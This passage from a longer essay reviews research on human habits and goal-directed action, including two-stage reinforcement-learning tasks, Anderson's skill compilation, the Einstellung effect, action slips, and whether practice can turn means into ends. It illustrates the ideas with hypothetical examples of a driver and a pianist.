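After winning a trial, people tended to repeat the second key on a different machine only if they had also repeated the first key. They were also quicker when they completed the old pair. In a separate analysis, they tended to repeat the second key only if they responded within about 0.44 seconds, which fits a response they had prepared before the machine appeared. Dezfouli and Balleine also compared two families of models and found a probability of about 99% in favour of the family with sequences.

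This is good evidence that people form short sequences, even within one session, but it is less clear that sequences account for all habits. Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that people might select the sequence itself by a cached value, without considering what it will achieve, and that their task couldn't detect this. To detect it, they propose adding a third step or making the result of the whole sequence worthless. In Daw's original version, the options swapped sides at random, so people couldn't learn a fixed series of key presses, yet they still showed a mixture of the two patterns. Sequences can explain that only if choosing a symbol, wherever it appears, counts as an action.

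In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) separated the explanations in two further experiments and found evidence for both. Participants used cached values and also chose whole sequences by planning, so "habit" probably covers more than one mechanism even within a single task.

Evidence from two-stage tasks is also open to a more basic objection. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports that participants often misunderstand these tasks, and that someone who plans carefully with a mistaken picture of the task can appear to rely partly on habit. Participants may also have had little reason to plan well. Kool and colleagues simulated Daw's task and several variants, including Dezfouli and Balleine's, and found that planners earned no more than learners with cached values.

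Distraction shifts the balance from planning toward habit, as one would expect. In an experiment Kool and colleagues describe, people showed almost no sign of planning on trials where they also had to hold two numbers in mind. If Ruth misses the turning for her sister's while arguing with a passenger, the cause may be similar.

### Any step can be cached

A decision usually has several steps, and Haith and Krakauer argue that practice can cache any of them. They also distinguish caching from ordinary remembering. Recalling an answer takes time and can itself improve with practice, whereas a cached link leads straight from the situation to the response. Tenison and Anderson made much the same distinction between their second and third phases of learning arithmetic.

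Their driver who keeps stopping at red after the rules change has cached one step, "red light, so stop". She might instead have cached the next step ("stop, so press this pedal"), or a single link from the light to the pedal, and these fail under different changes:

| What the driver has cached | If green now means stop | If someone swaps the brake and accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She copes, slowly | She copes, slowly |
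| Red light, so stop | She still stops at red | She finds the right pedal |
| Stop, so press this pedal | She stops at green | She speeds up when she means to stop |
| Red light, so press this pedal | She still brakes at red | She speeds up at red lights |

After the swap, a driver who has learned to press a particular pedal to stop has an outdated means, while a driver who keeps stopping at red has an outdated subgoal.

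Two separately cached steps would also differ from a single link from light to pedal, even though both would produce the same movement at a red light. If a child runs into the road, a driver who has cached "stop, so press this pedal" can use that step immediately because she again has the goal of stopping, whereas a link that starts from a red light would not help her.

Whether an experimenter finds a habit can depend on what the test changes. The same driver might seem to have no habit when tested only with swapped pedals, but completely habitual when tested with new traffic lights. Haith and Krakauer also think that people can cache supporting steps, such as deciding what to look at, which would save effort without fixing the final choice. That would explain how someone can find a task easy and still respond to a change in its goal.

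An experiment by Momennejad and colleagues has been cited as an example of caching the link from a goal to the actions that achieve it. People adjusted well when they learned that a different destination now earned the reward. They adjusted less well when the destination stayed the same but they needed different actions to reach it.

Balleine and Dezfouli describe another split, in rats, between a reward's value and its effect as a cue. The rats learned to alternate between two actions that earned different rewards, so the first reward regularly came just before the second action. The experimenters then withheld all rewards until the rats stopped performing the actions, and gave them the first reward without requiring an action. The rats took the second action, even when the experimenters had made the first reward unattractive. Receiving that reward had become a cue for the next action. If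 it had reminded the rats how to get more of it, they would have taken the first action instead.

In a similar experiment, rats put less effort into the action a cue had prompted if they no longer wanted what that action earned. An old association determined which action the cue prompted, but the rats' present wants still affected whether they went through with it.

People may also combine the two methods within a single plan. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people think a few steps ahead and then use a cached value for everything beyond. Under time pressure they plan fewer steps. Ruth might work out how to get round some roadworks and on to the motorway, and assume that the motorway is a good place to be because it always has been. If it is closed that day,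 her planning will take her to a road she can't use.

### Habitual choice of what to aim for

Planning requires a goal. In the talk *The Paradox of Automatic Planning*, Cushman (2013) asked how people come up with goals in the first place. On a free Saturday, Ruth could drive to any of thousands of places. If she had to work out the consequences of going to each one, choosing would take too long.

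In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, Cushman and Morris (2015) propose that habit narrows the set of goals people consider. In their account, people store how rewarding it has been to aim for a certain result, use that to choose a goal, and then plan how to achieve it. They built this mechanism into a reinforcement learning model to examine its advantages and drawbacks, and then tested people on a task that required a series of decisions. Participants used the method without being told to. According to Haith and Krakauer's summary, people tended to aim for whichever state had been highly rewarding in the past, but remained flexible about how to get there.

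An invented example shows how a habit of choosing a goal differs from a habit of action. Ruth drives to the north market by the ring road and finds a £20 note in the car park. The find was luck, so if she plans everything, it should not affect where she goes next week. If she caches the value of actions, she will be more inclined to take the ring road. If she caches the value of goals, she will be more inclined to go to the north market, even when the ring road is closed and she has to find a way through unfamiliar streets. Her behaviour would then look deliberate and goal-directed to anyone watching her consult a map.

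That last possibility complicates any simple contrast between habit and planning. Flexible, intelligent effort is usually good evidence that a person is acting for a goal, and it would be here too, but it would not be evidence that she had considered whether the goal was still worth pursuing.

Such habits can be useful. Kool and colleagues mention someone who always checks the traffic reports before leaving work. Her habit supplies the subgoal of checking, though she may have to search for a radio station to do it, and what she hears helps her plan the drive. A habit can also supply a subgoal that is no longer useful. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (Sharp, Russek and colleagues) reports that people with more than one goal tend to persist in trying to avoid punishment.

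In tasks like Cushman and Morris's, the choice between subgoals becomes habitual. People come to aim for a state because aiming for it has led to reward, without working out afresh whether it will again. Practice gives them new goals in that sense, but these are subgoals, like stopping at a red light, and they matter to people because of the reward that follows. The word "value" can be confusing here, because a cached value is an estimate of how much reward a choice will bring, and someone can hold a high estimate for a subgoal without caring about it for its own sake.

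Suppose the north market stops selling food, and Ruth, who went there only to buy food, finds herself driving there again. Her goal of buying food no longer controls where she drives, a higher-level choice than how she steers. When she sees the empty stalls, she will be annoyed and go somewhere else for her vegetables. If she had come to want the market for its own sake, she would still choose to go after thinking it over, even with a full fridge and knowing there was nothing to buy.

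## Whether the goal stays in charge of a compiled skill

When Ruth drives to a market that no longer sells food, a choice she has made many times no longer depends on her reason for making it. Compiling a skill shouldn't have this effect, according to Anderson, whose theory introduced the idea. He argues that a compiled rule is about as safe as the slow reasoning it replaces, because practice mostly speeds up what the person was already doing for their own reasons.

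### Anderson's argument

He doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs three:

1. People compile only sequences of steps that have succeeded. While they were still working from instructions, each step had to get past all their other rules, including any that detect a conflict between goals.
2. The compiled rule keeps the goal in its IF part.
3. Compilation makes behaviour faster and changes little else.

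If these are all true, the compiled skill stays consistent with the person's goals. Anderson says compiled rules are "guaranteed to be likewise consistent with the system's goal structure". He also claims that behaviour stays the same except for "possible reorderings of specificity relations", which refers to a well-known way in which practice makes people worse at solving problems.

### Getting stuck in a practised method

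The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the Einstellung effect in 1942 with puzzles about water jars. In a standard version, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 cups, and the task is to measure out 100. The solver fills the largest jar, then pours from it to fill the 21-cup jar once and the 3-cup jar twice, which leaves 100 cups (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several more puzzles with the same solution, the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 cups, and the target is 20. The same method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is simpler to fill the 23-cup jar and pour off 3. People who have practiced the long method tend to use it here, even though those who start with this puzzle tend to see the short one.

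Anderson explains the effect with a version from geometry. Students repeatedly proved that two angles were equal by first proving that two triangles were congruent (the same shape and size). They then saw a diagram in which the two angles were opposite each other where two straight lines crossed. Such angles are always equal, so the students could have finished the proof in one step, but they still used congruent triangles.

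Before the practice, a student in ACT has two rules that could apply:

- IF the goal is to prove two angles equal, and they lie opposite each other where two lines cross, THEN they are equal.
- IF the goal is to prove two angles equal, THEN find a triangle around each angle and prove the triangles congruent.

The rule about crossing lines takes precedence because it is more specific. With practice, though, composition merges the triangle rule with the steps that usually follow it, and the merged rule picks up their conditions:

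- IF the goal is to prove two angles equal, and each is part of a triangle, and the three sides of one triangle match the three sides of the other, THEN the triangles are congruent, and the subgoal is to use this to prove the angles equal.

Neither rule is now more specific, because each applies in some situations where the other doesn't. ACT therefore chooses by strength, and the triangle rule has just been used successfully many times.

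A simpler explanation would be that practice strengthened the first step of the triangle method, without any merging. Anderson rejects this because people who solve the jar puzzles get attached to one sequence of pourings and overlook other, simpler subtractions.

He also draws on Clayton Lewis, who in 1978 gave the name *perfect composite* to a merged rule that speeds up a system without changing what it does. Perfect composites could never produce Einstellung. But Lewis noted that several natural ways of merging rules give imperfect composites, and ACT's method does too. Compilation in Anderson's own theory can therefore change what a system does as well as its speed.

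This does little damage to Anderson's argument as far as the main goal is concerned. The student still wants to prove the angles equal, and the proof is valid. "Outdated means" is too strong, since the stored method still works and only takes more work than necessary. Anderson regards the effect as a rare side effect of a useful adjustment, because a sequence that has worked lately will probably work again, and he credits Luchins with some cleverness for designing puzzles that expose the drawback. But the student presumably also wants to finish the exercise quickly, and the stored method works against that goal without the student noticing.

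### Checks and subgoals that drop out

The claim that people compile only successful sequences is weaker than it sounds, because a "successful" sequence may just be one that hasn't yet caused noticeable trouble. In Anderson's program, ACT, composition merges rules simply because one followed the other while the system was solving a problem. When ACT later adjusts its rules, it counts a rule as successful unless something marks the result as wrong.

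In Anderson's lever example, a factory worker has instructions to close a guard and then pull a lever. She also has her own rule: IF you are about to pull the lever and somebody's hand is near the blade, THEN stop. While she is working from the instructions, this rule can interrupt her between the two steps, and it takes precedence because it is more specific. But nobody's hand is near the blade on any of her first 200 attempts, so the rule never applies. Composition merges only rules that have applied, so it leaves this one out when it combines closing the guard and pulling the lever into a single rule. She then has no moment between the steps when the check could stop her.

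She still wants not to hurt anyone, but her behaviour no longer depends on that goal, which she never needed to act on during practice. It still depends on her goal of getting the job done, so this is loss of goal control for only one of her two goals. An observer who saw her pull the lever at the wrong moment might conclude that she didn't care about safety.

Gradual compilation, which Anderson sees as a safeguard, protects a worker only from dangers that arise while she is still partly following the instructions. It doesn't protect a worker who first puts a hand near the blade in her fifth year on the job.

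ACT has another remedy, called *discrimination*. When the system marks a rule's result as wrong, it compares that occasion with one where the rule worked and adds a difference between them to the rule's condition. It picks the difference partly at random, so it may need several attempts to find the one that matters. The worker could recover her check this way, but only after an accident or a near miss.

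Compilation also removes subgoals. In one of Anderson's geometry examples, one rule sets the subgoal of matching a statement to the diagram, and a later rule drops it once it is met. The merged rule does neither, which makes it shorter but also removes the only record of what the step was for.

When Ruth was learning to drive, her instructor's word "mirror" stood for the subgoal of finding out whether anything was behind her. Years later, she goes straight from wanting to turn to glancing up at the mirror. In a hired van with no rear window, she glances up, sees a stack of boxes, and turns. If she still had the subgoal, she would have realised she hadn't achieved it and used the door mirrors. Her final goals haven't changed, but her way of achieving a subgoal she no longer thinks about is out of date. Much the same happens to the driver who has cached a single link from a red light to a pedal.

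### How a rule can keep a goal and still ignore it

Composition can't remove the goal that starts a sequence, because the merged rule keeps everything in the first rule's IF part. Proceduralization removes only clauses that match facts in long-term memory. Anderson considers this harmless because such facts "are always true".

ACT's rules can also change after compilation, through *generalization*. The program compares two rules and creates a new one from what they have in common, with a blank wherever they differ. A child who has learned to say "my coat" and "my ball" can get from these a rule for saying "my" with any object. The same process could, in principle, blank out a goal. Suppose Ruth has these two rules:

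- IF the goal is to get to the office, and you are at the roundabout, THEN take the third exit.
- IF the goal is to get to the gym, and you are at the roundabout, THEN take the third exit.

From these, ACT could create a third:

- IF the goal is to get *somewhere*, and you are at the roundabout, THEN take the third exit.

Ruth has a more specific rule for visits to her sister (take the first exit), which should take precedence. But she makes that trip once a month and drives to the office every day. The stronger general rule can therefore apply instead, as it does when a child says "mans", and Ruth takes the third exit on the way to her sister's. The general rule does have a goal in its condition, but any destination would satisfy it. Anderson's second premise can therefore be true of a rule that no longer serves the person's current goal.

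### Whether habits need a goal at all

Some psychologists think habits depend on goals even less than this. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, argue that a familiar situation brings a practised response to mind directly. They are replying to Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), who argue in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* that all behaviour has a purpose.

Both sides discuss a professor who walks up to the entrance he has used for years, even though he knows it is closed for renovation. On the first view, the familiar sights along his walk prompt him to take the old route, and he begins to pursue a goal only when he reaches the barrier. On the second view, he still has the goal of using the old entrance, and it is briefly stronger than his goal of using the new one.

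Kruglanski and Szumowska point out that habits respond when a reward loses its value or becomes less likely. The response may be slower than usual, they say, because people pay less attention to the results of routine actions. If a habit lasts long after its original goal is gone, they think it has probably become attached to a different goal. Some devaluation experiments fit this account well. Overtrained rats stop pressing the lever once they taste the food they now dislike, and de Wit and colleagues' participants pressed less for a snack they had already eaten their fill of, even after thousands of presses.

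The opposing evidence comes from several kinds of study. Wood, Mazar and Neal describe one in which experimenters showed people the names of places where they usually ran, too briefly for them to notice. Frequent runners were then faster to detect the words "running" and "jogging". Prompting frequent runners with their own goals for running didn't have this effect, but it did for occasional runners. This is evidence that a place can bring running to mind, but it doesn't show that anyone went for a run because of it.

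In a study of students who moved to a new university, those with strong exercise habits kept exercising, whatever they intended, if the setting was similar in both places (an indoor track, for example). If the setting had changed, only those with strong intentions to exercise kept it up. In another experiment, hungry people learned to choose carrots whenever a certain abstract image appeared. When they could have M&Ms instead, those with long training chose carrots more often with the image on the screen than without it. Because the image had no meaning, it is hard to see what goal it could have activated.

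Tiredness also separates the influence of habits from that of goals. On days when people had tired themselves out by using their non-dominant hand for tasks like answering the phone, they performed more of their habitual actions than on days when they were rested. These included both good habits and bad ones that worked against their goals.

The cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn are a more doubtful case. Those with strong popcorn habits ate it despite saying they disliked it, and neither hunger nor liking explained the effect. The psychologist Jan De Houwer suggested, much as Du and colleagues did, that these people valued popcorn as part of the outing. Wood, Mazar and Neal reply that they would then have reported liking it more. That doesn't seem to follow, because someone can value having popcorn with a film and still find this particular popcorn horrible.

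They also complain, more generally, that nobody can refute the goal-driven view, because however many goals an experimenter rules out, a critic could always propose another after seeing the results. De Houwer himself has acknowledged this problem.

The complaint is fair when critics propose the goal afterwards, but an experimenter can test a goal specified in advance. If the professor really wanted to use the old entrance, he should mind at least a little when he reaches his office by another door. If he doesn't mind, and would have taken any door that got him there, then "the goal of using the old entrance" is just another name for his habit.

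### Arguing over the same data

The two sides have also disagreed about the results of three studies. De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues, in *Kicking the habit* (2018), argue that a test for habit is valid only if it is sensitive enough and changes the outcome people are working for. In their studies, people practised pressing a left or right key in response to pictures of fruit and earned points for correct responses. The experimenters then told them that the old responses would no longer earn points and the alternative ones would. People switched without much difficulty, even on the "incongruent" items, which researchers designed to encourage habits. De Houwer and colleagues took this as a sign that people had been working for the points all along.

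Wood, Mazar and Neal obtained the response times, which nobody had reported. They reasoned that if people had to hold back an old response, they would be slower even when they got the answer right. People were indeed slower on the incongruent items. The fitted equation gives the gap between those items and the others, in milliseconds:

> gap = 2 × (103.5 − 2.84 × trials since the announcement)

That is about 201 milliseconds on the first trial, 105 on the eighteenth and 3 on the thirty-sixth, as if people were suppressing an old response and gradually replacing it.

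However, people could respond slowly to an incongruent item even without a habit, because the same fruit is the signal for one key and the reward for the other. Wood, Mazar and Neal also concede that everyone had practised all the items extensively, so they had no unpractised responses to compare. De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) called the reanalysis misleading and said that a finer-grained analysis of the same data supports the goal-directed account.

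### Slips without much practice

People in one study reported six or seven *action slips* a week, in which they did something other than what they intended. Many slips repeat an old habit. In *Out of Habit*, Amaya gives the example of writing last year's date on a cheque in early January. Someone who does this knows what year it is and wants to write it correctly, but neither the knowledge nor the goal controls what they write. Amaya regards slips as a challenge to theories in which people's beliefs guide what they do intentionally.

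In *Action Slips* (2025), Wood (a different Wood) and Mitchell found a reason not to treat every such slip as a sign of a well-practised habit. Their participants learned to move a joystick one way when the screen turned green, to earn points towards jellybeans, and the other way when it turned blue, to earn points towards Pringles. In the test, a picture first showed them which food they could earn. The screen then turned green or blue, but the colour now meant only that it was time to move, and the experimenters told people to ignore which colour it was. On half of the trials, the screen turned the colour that had been paired with the wrong movement.

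People made more mistakes on those trials, as expected if the colour prompted a habit. But the effect appeared both in people who had done only 24 training trials and in people who had done 240. The data were nearly five times as likely if the amount of training didn't change the size of the effect as if it did. After the shorter training, people made these extra mistakes only when they had little time to prepare. A response that develops gradually through repetition should barely have formed after 24 trials.

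In another experiment, Wood and Mitchell showed both foods and crossed out the one that was worth nothing. The extra mistakes then largely disappeared, though the statistical evidence for their absence was weak. The cross may have made the goal easier to keep in mind, and a leaderboard may have made people try harder. In both experiments, the researchers excluded anyone with less than 80% accuracy, in case they had misunderstood the task. The 39 people excluded from the 171 in the training comparison may have included some of the most habitual.

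Some slips may come from losing track of the goal rather than from a strong habit overpowering it. In *Distraction and action slips in an everyday task*, Botvinick (2005) describes one such explanation, in which someone sugars her coffee twice because she fails to check whether she has already done it. But long practice also matters, since people in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment went back to an old key under time pressure only if they had practised it extensively.

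The evidence fits a mixture better than either extreme view. In a two-week study that Wood, Mazar and Neal describe, people wore devices that recorded their physical activity. On days when they strongly intended to exercise, the strength of their exercise habits made no difference, but on days when they didn't, those with stronger habits were more active. Hommel (2019) goes further in *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, claiming that almost every action is both willed and habitual. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a proposal by Balleine and Dezfouli that would explain how an action could be both. In their proposal, a cue brings to mind a response and its usual result, and the more the person values that result, the more likely they are to respond.

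Wood, Mazar and Neal also point out that someone who reaches for her seat belt out of habit is doing what her goal of staying safe requires, but she needn't have that goal in mind, even unconsciously. They call such a habit *goal-aligned*. Anderson's argument gives good reason to expect compiled skills to be aligned with the goals people had when they learned them. But we can't tell whether the skills still depend on those goals until the goals or the circumstances change.

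### The telephone rule in three situations

Anderson's rule for calling Mary (IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 432-2815) makes this easier to see.

If Mary's number changes, the rule becomes an outdated means of calling her, because proceduralization built in a fact that turned out not to be "always true". Once you learn the new number, you will want to use it, though you may keep dialing the old one for a while.

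Suppose you have quarrelled with Mary and no longer want to call her. If Anderson is right about what the rule contains, it doesn't apply, however many times you have used it, because you never form the goal of dialling. If you used to value Mary's company for its own sake, you have changed a final goal, but the quarrel caused the change, not the practice. This case is analogous to outcome devaluation. If you found yourself dialling anyway, you would have lost goal control.

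In the last situation, you pick up the phone to call your dentist, and the sight of the keypad starts you dialling Mary's number, 432-2815. This is a loss of goal control. Composition and proceduralization alone could not cause it, because the goal of dialling Mary's number would still be in the rule's condition. It would require either a rule so general that the goal of calling anybody satisfies it, or a direct link from the keypad to the digits, of the kind that value-free repetition creates.

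Kruglanski and Szumowska might say that the keypad reminded you of Mary and revived an old wish to talk to her. If you are pleased to hear her voice when she picks up, they may be right, but if you apologise and hang up, it is hard to see what goal the call served.

### Control during a skilled performance

Dialling is an unusually rigid skill. You press the same keys in the same order every time, so the goal has little effect beyond starting the sequence. In tennis or driving, no two performances are the same, but a goal might still start an action without influencing how it goes. Philosophers disagree about how far this is true of experts.

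Gilbert Ryle contrasted habit with skill in 1949. *Beyond automaticity* (Pacherie and Mylopoulos, 2021) quotes him as saying that each performance of a mere habit is "a replica of its predecessors", whereas in intelligent practice each performance "is modified by its predecessors". People acquire habits through drill and skills through training, which uses criticism and example to develop the learner's own judgement. Ryle would presumably have called the telephone rule a habit, although Anderson offers it as an example of how skills develop. But Ryle's sense of "habit" is broader than the one outcome devaluation tests for. Someone might fold her laundry exactly the same way every week and still do it only because she wants it folded.

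In 1986, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described expertise as the last of five stages. Beginners follow rules, while experts mostly respond to familiar situations without deliberating. They wrote that when things are going normally, experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions, they do what normally works". Luchins designed his puzzles to catch people who rely on this approach.

Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, propose instead that deliberate thought contributes to nearly all skilled action. Their theory, called Mesh, accepts that practice makes parts of a performance automatic, but holds that skilled people use the attention this frees to choose strategies and adapt to the circumstances. Competitive climbers, for example, get four minutes to study a wall they have never seen, and several of them may climb it in different ways, including some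 that the route's designers never thought of.

Christensen later applied the theory to mountain biking. In Christensen and Bicknell's *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* (2022), he was the learner, with several years of experience but a beginner's technique, and Bicknell, an expert rider, taught him. He had to adapt to major changes in his technique, and then to a different bike, while riding over logs and up and down rocky slopes. He adjusted more fluently than older theories would predict. Christensen and Bicknell argue that the adjustments were too large for automatic corrections, and too fast and complex for the slow, general-purpose reasoning that those theories allow. Christensen also kept reassessing his plan for each obstacle as he rode, and sometimes changed the plan or gave up halfway.

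A single rider who helped invent the theory is weak evidence for it. The most convincing detail may be that he understood an important technique in the abstract and thought he was using it, until Bicknell noticed that he wasn't. Someone can evidently have the right goal and the right idea, pay close attention, and still not control what their body does.

Fridland (2014) argues in *They've lost control* that a theory of skill must explain exactly how a performer adjusts and guides an action. She objects that Dreyfus and Jason Stanley both treat this control as passive and mechanical. In her view, skilled people control their strategy and the details of their movements, and their attention automatically goes to whatever matters for their goal. Almost the opposite happened to Shiffrin and Schneider's participants, whose attention went to letters they were trying to ignore.

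Fridland also rejects the common compromise that an intelligent plan directs unintelligent movements. *Skilled bodily capacities* (2019), which discusses another of her papers, explains that she sees flexible thinking even in fine motor control, because people improve their movements by building models of the actions they perform.

Pacherie and Mylopoulos argue that skilled action is intelligent because it is flexible, and they distinguish three things it can respond to. A tennis player such as Rafael Nadal adjusts to tiny differences in the speed and spin of the ball. He also recognises what both players' positions mean for the point. Finally, his shots depend on his intentions. If he has decided to play aggressively from the back of the court, he is more likely to hit a deep backhand than a drop shot when both are possible. He can change the plan if his opponent defends better than expected.

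Anderson's conclusion depends on the last of these, sensitivity to what the person intends. Elite athletes may be unusually sensitive in this way, since they train for changing situations and constantly work to improve. Ruth doesn't train this way on her drive to work. She corrects the steering at once when a gust of wind catches the car, but she can do this while driving to the wrong building.

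## How practice can change what a person wants

When Ruth drives to the wrong building, she is annoyed and turns around, because practice has changed what she does but not what she wants. But she also deliberately goes on drives with no destination and enjoys them, so driving may have become a new final goal for her.

Another hypothetical person, a musician named Daniel, is a clearer case. He began practising the piano at seven because it pleased his father. He is now forty, his father is dead, and he plays most evenings with nobody listening. He seems to want to play for its own sake. This change came after thousands of hours of practice, but it is less obvious that the practice caused it.

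### Means that become ends

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, explained the love of money by association. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people want it for what it buys. But they so often connect it with the things they enjoy that they come to want it for itself, and a miser may care more about having it than spending it. Mill thought virtue could develop in the same way. People first value it as a means to happiness, and some later love it as "a part of their happiness".

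Mill needed this last phrase because he held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica*, found a "naked and glaring contradiction" between that view and the admission that people desire money in itself. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and money is neither. Moore was arguing about ethics, but his objection also matters for whether practice changes goals, because "part of happiness" could describe two kinds of miser. One wants coins for the pleasure of owning them, so he has found a new means to an old final goal, like Ruth if she drives only to calm down. The other wants the coins themselves, so he has a new final goal.

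According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill also accepted that people can act conscientiously from a habit of willing rather than from any inclination. So he thought that a person who had done the right thing for years might love doing it, or might just be in the habit of deciding to.

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, turned the idea that means become ends into a general theory of personality. A motive is *functionally autonomous* if it grew out of an earlier motive but no longer depends on it. Allport was arguing against Freud and others who traced every adult interest to a few basic instincts. His examples include a sailor who went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker, a student who takes a subject to please his parents and ends up absorbed in it for life, and a musician who learns an instrument because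 somebody's criticism stung him and later loves it more than anything.

Allport supported these everyday cases with research, but psychologists had not yet developed outcome devaluation, and much of his evidence fits other explanations at least as well:

| What Allport reports | A likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rats that learned a task while hungry often still performed it when full | Loss of goal control |
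| Rats kept taking a long path for a time after learning a shorter one | Outdated means |
| Rats treated with an irritant still cleaned their ears unusually often a month later, when no irritation remained | Loss of goal control |
| Workers kept up a faster pace after their employer withdrew a bonus | A habit, or a new standard of what counts as a day's work |
| Students became absorbed in subjects they had first chosen for other reasons | Change of final goal |

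Only the students clearly seem to want something new, and the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal. Allport adds that people tend to be interested in what they are good at. Skill may create the interest, but people also practise more when they already like something.

Even in the anecdotes, an old motive may have survived or a new reward may have replaced it. The banker may miss the company of a crew, and the student may have started to enjoy being the cleverest person in the room. Behaviourists of the time suggested that familiar surroundings could revive an old interest, as when a sunny June day makes an angler want to go fishing. Allport replied that this explanation treats interests as too passive, since people seek out whatever interests them. He is probably right, but his reply doesn't rule out a new reward. As in the dispute over whether habits serve hidden goals, researchers need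 to specify the reward in advance for a test to be useful.

The psychologist William McDougall raised a different problem. If means turn into motives through use, the skills people have practised most should be the ones they most want to exercise. Yet hardly anyone has a passion for getting dressed. Allport accepted the point and revised the theory. He decided that the motive comes from "the imperfect talent and the habit-in-the-making", and fades once a skill is complete. A learner driver is eager to master the car, but an experienced driver mostly uses it to get somewhere. Art and science remain absorbing because nobody ever finishes them. (He allows a few exceptions, such as people who like walking or talking for its own sake.)

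If Allport's revision is right, compiling a skill until it is fully automatic tends to remove this kind of motive. Daniel no longer gets any satisfaction from playing a scale correctly. He keeps playing the piano because of the Schubert sonata he still can't play as he would like.

### Rewards that spread to earlier steps

The experimental counterpart of Mill's association is learned reward, in which a signal or step that reliably comes before a reward can become rewarding too. In the 1930s, for example, chimpanzees learned to work for poker chips that they could exchange for fruit.

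The formula for cached values shows how this could happen. The value of each step moves towards the value of whatever follows it:

> new V = V + rate × (value of the next step − V)

Suppose that Daniel's father smiles whenever Daniel finishes a piece, that the smile is worth 1 to Daniel, and that the learning rate is 0.1. After 30 pieces, finishing a piece has a value of 0.96 to him. The value of sitting down at the piano also rises, a little later, because sitting down leads to finishing a piece.

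The same formula predicts that the value will disappear if the smiles stop and nothing replaces them. After another 30 pieces, the value of finishing a piece falls to 0.04, and the value of sitting down then falls too. On this account, Daniel would have lost interest within a few months of his father's death. The steps had value only because they led to the smiles, so none of them became a final goal.

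Some learned rewards depend less on whether the animal still wants the original reward. In an experiment that Parkinson and colleagues published in 2005, rats were exposed to a signal that regularly came before food. The experimenters then made the rats stop wanting the food, but the rats still learned a new response that produced only the signal. The signal was therefore still somewhat rewarding after the rats had stopped wanting the food. This is closer to a new final goal than any result from ordinary devaluation experiments, where a rat only repeats an old response.

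It is still far from a lifelong interest. Learned rewards usually weaken if the original reward never returns, and Allport himself pointed out that a dog stops salivating at a bell unless food sometimes follows. Mill's miser is a poor test because money can still buy things, which keeps the association from fading.

### Learning to enjoy an activity

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. He judged whether this training had worked by what the person enjoyed. Someone who turns down a third glass of wine is temperate if they are content to do so, but not if they resent it.

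For Aristotle, a just person must know what she is doing and choose it for its own sake, so this kind of habituation is almost the opposite of what keeps a rat pressing a lever. Practice helps because some things are hard to appreciate without doing them. In an essay on Aristotle, the philosopher Myles Burnyeat compared moral training to learning to enjoy music or skiing, where a person discovers that the activity is enjoyable by learning to enjoy it.

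Compilation could indirectly help change what a person wants, by freeing their attention for something other than the skill itself that they come to enjoy. At seven, Daniel had to think about his fingers and could barely hear the piece. Once he could play without thinking about them, he could listen to how the left hand answered the right, and he found that he loved it.

Experiments offer some evidence that repetition can change tastes. People tend to like things more simply because they have encountered them before. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) describes this *mere exposure effect* as robust across many domains. In a 2003 trial by Jane Wardle and colleagues, parents offered young children a taste of a disliked vegetable every day for two weeks. These children came to like the vegetable more than did children whose parents had received only advice. But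 coming to like a vegetable is a much smaller change than coming to love justice, and none of these experiments tested anything like moral training.

Repetition can also put people off. Many children made to practise an instrument give it up as soon as their parents let them. Aristotle observed that playing the lyre produces both good and bad players, and he attributed the difference to how they are taught, which suggests that repetition alone isn't enough.

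Alternatively, Daniel's final goals may never have changed. Some economists think people discover their tastes through experience, in which case he might always have been someone who would love Schubert once he could follow the music. From the outside, discovering a taste looks much the same as acquiring one. Either way, he now acts for the sake of the music, which he did not do at seven.

### Inferring wants from behaviour

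In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often learn what they like by watching what they do, the same way they would learn what a stranger likes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic illustrate this with a shopper who can't tell whether she likes a certain shampoo. She remembers buying it before, but may have forgotten that it was on special offer. She assumes she had a good reason and buys it again.

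According to this *self-perception theory*, Daniel might notice that he plays every evening and conclude that he must love it. He may be right, but Bem's theory describes how people explain their behaviour to themselves, and explaining a want doesn't necessarily create it.

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) proposes that a person who has already acted makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and then adopts them. His example is a baby who crawls to an edge and pulls back by instinct. The baby had no belief about heights, but can now come to believe that they are dangerous or want to avoid them.

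Cushman calls this rationalization a useful fiction. The baby didn't act for that reason, but the conclusion is useful because edges are dangerous. Instincts reflect what has worked for our ancestors, habits what has worked for us, and social norms what has worked for other people. Rationalization makes some of that information available for reasoning.

He considers the difficulty that rationalization can add to a mistake. Suppose you want biscuits and know that they are in the kitchen, but you walk into the living room. If you then decide that you never wanted biscuits, you are also wrong about what you wanted. Rationalization helps only if the things people do without reasoning are sensible often enough. Ruth's wrong turn on a Sunday is a mistake of this kind, but she doesn't conclude from it that she wants to go to work, because she knows where she meant to go. She might be easier to mislead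 about something vaguer, such as why she always spends her Saturdays at the market.

Of these accounts, Cushman's gives habit the most direct influence on what people want. If he is right, a person whose habit is no longer controlled by its original goal could end up with a new final goal. She would notice herself continuing the habit after it had stopped serving its purpose, supply a new purpose, and from then on act for that purpose.

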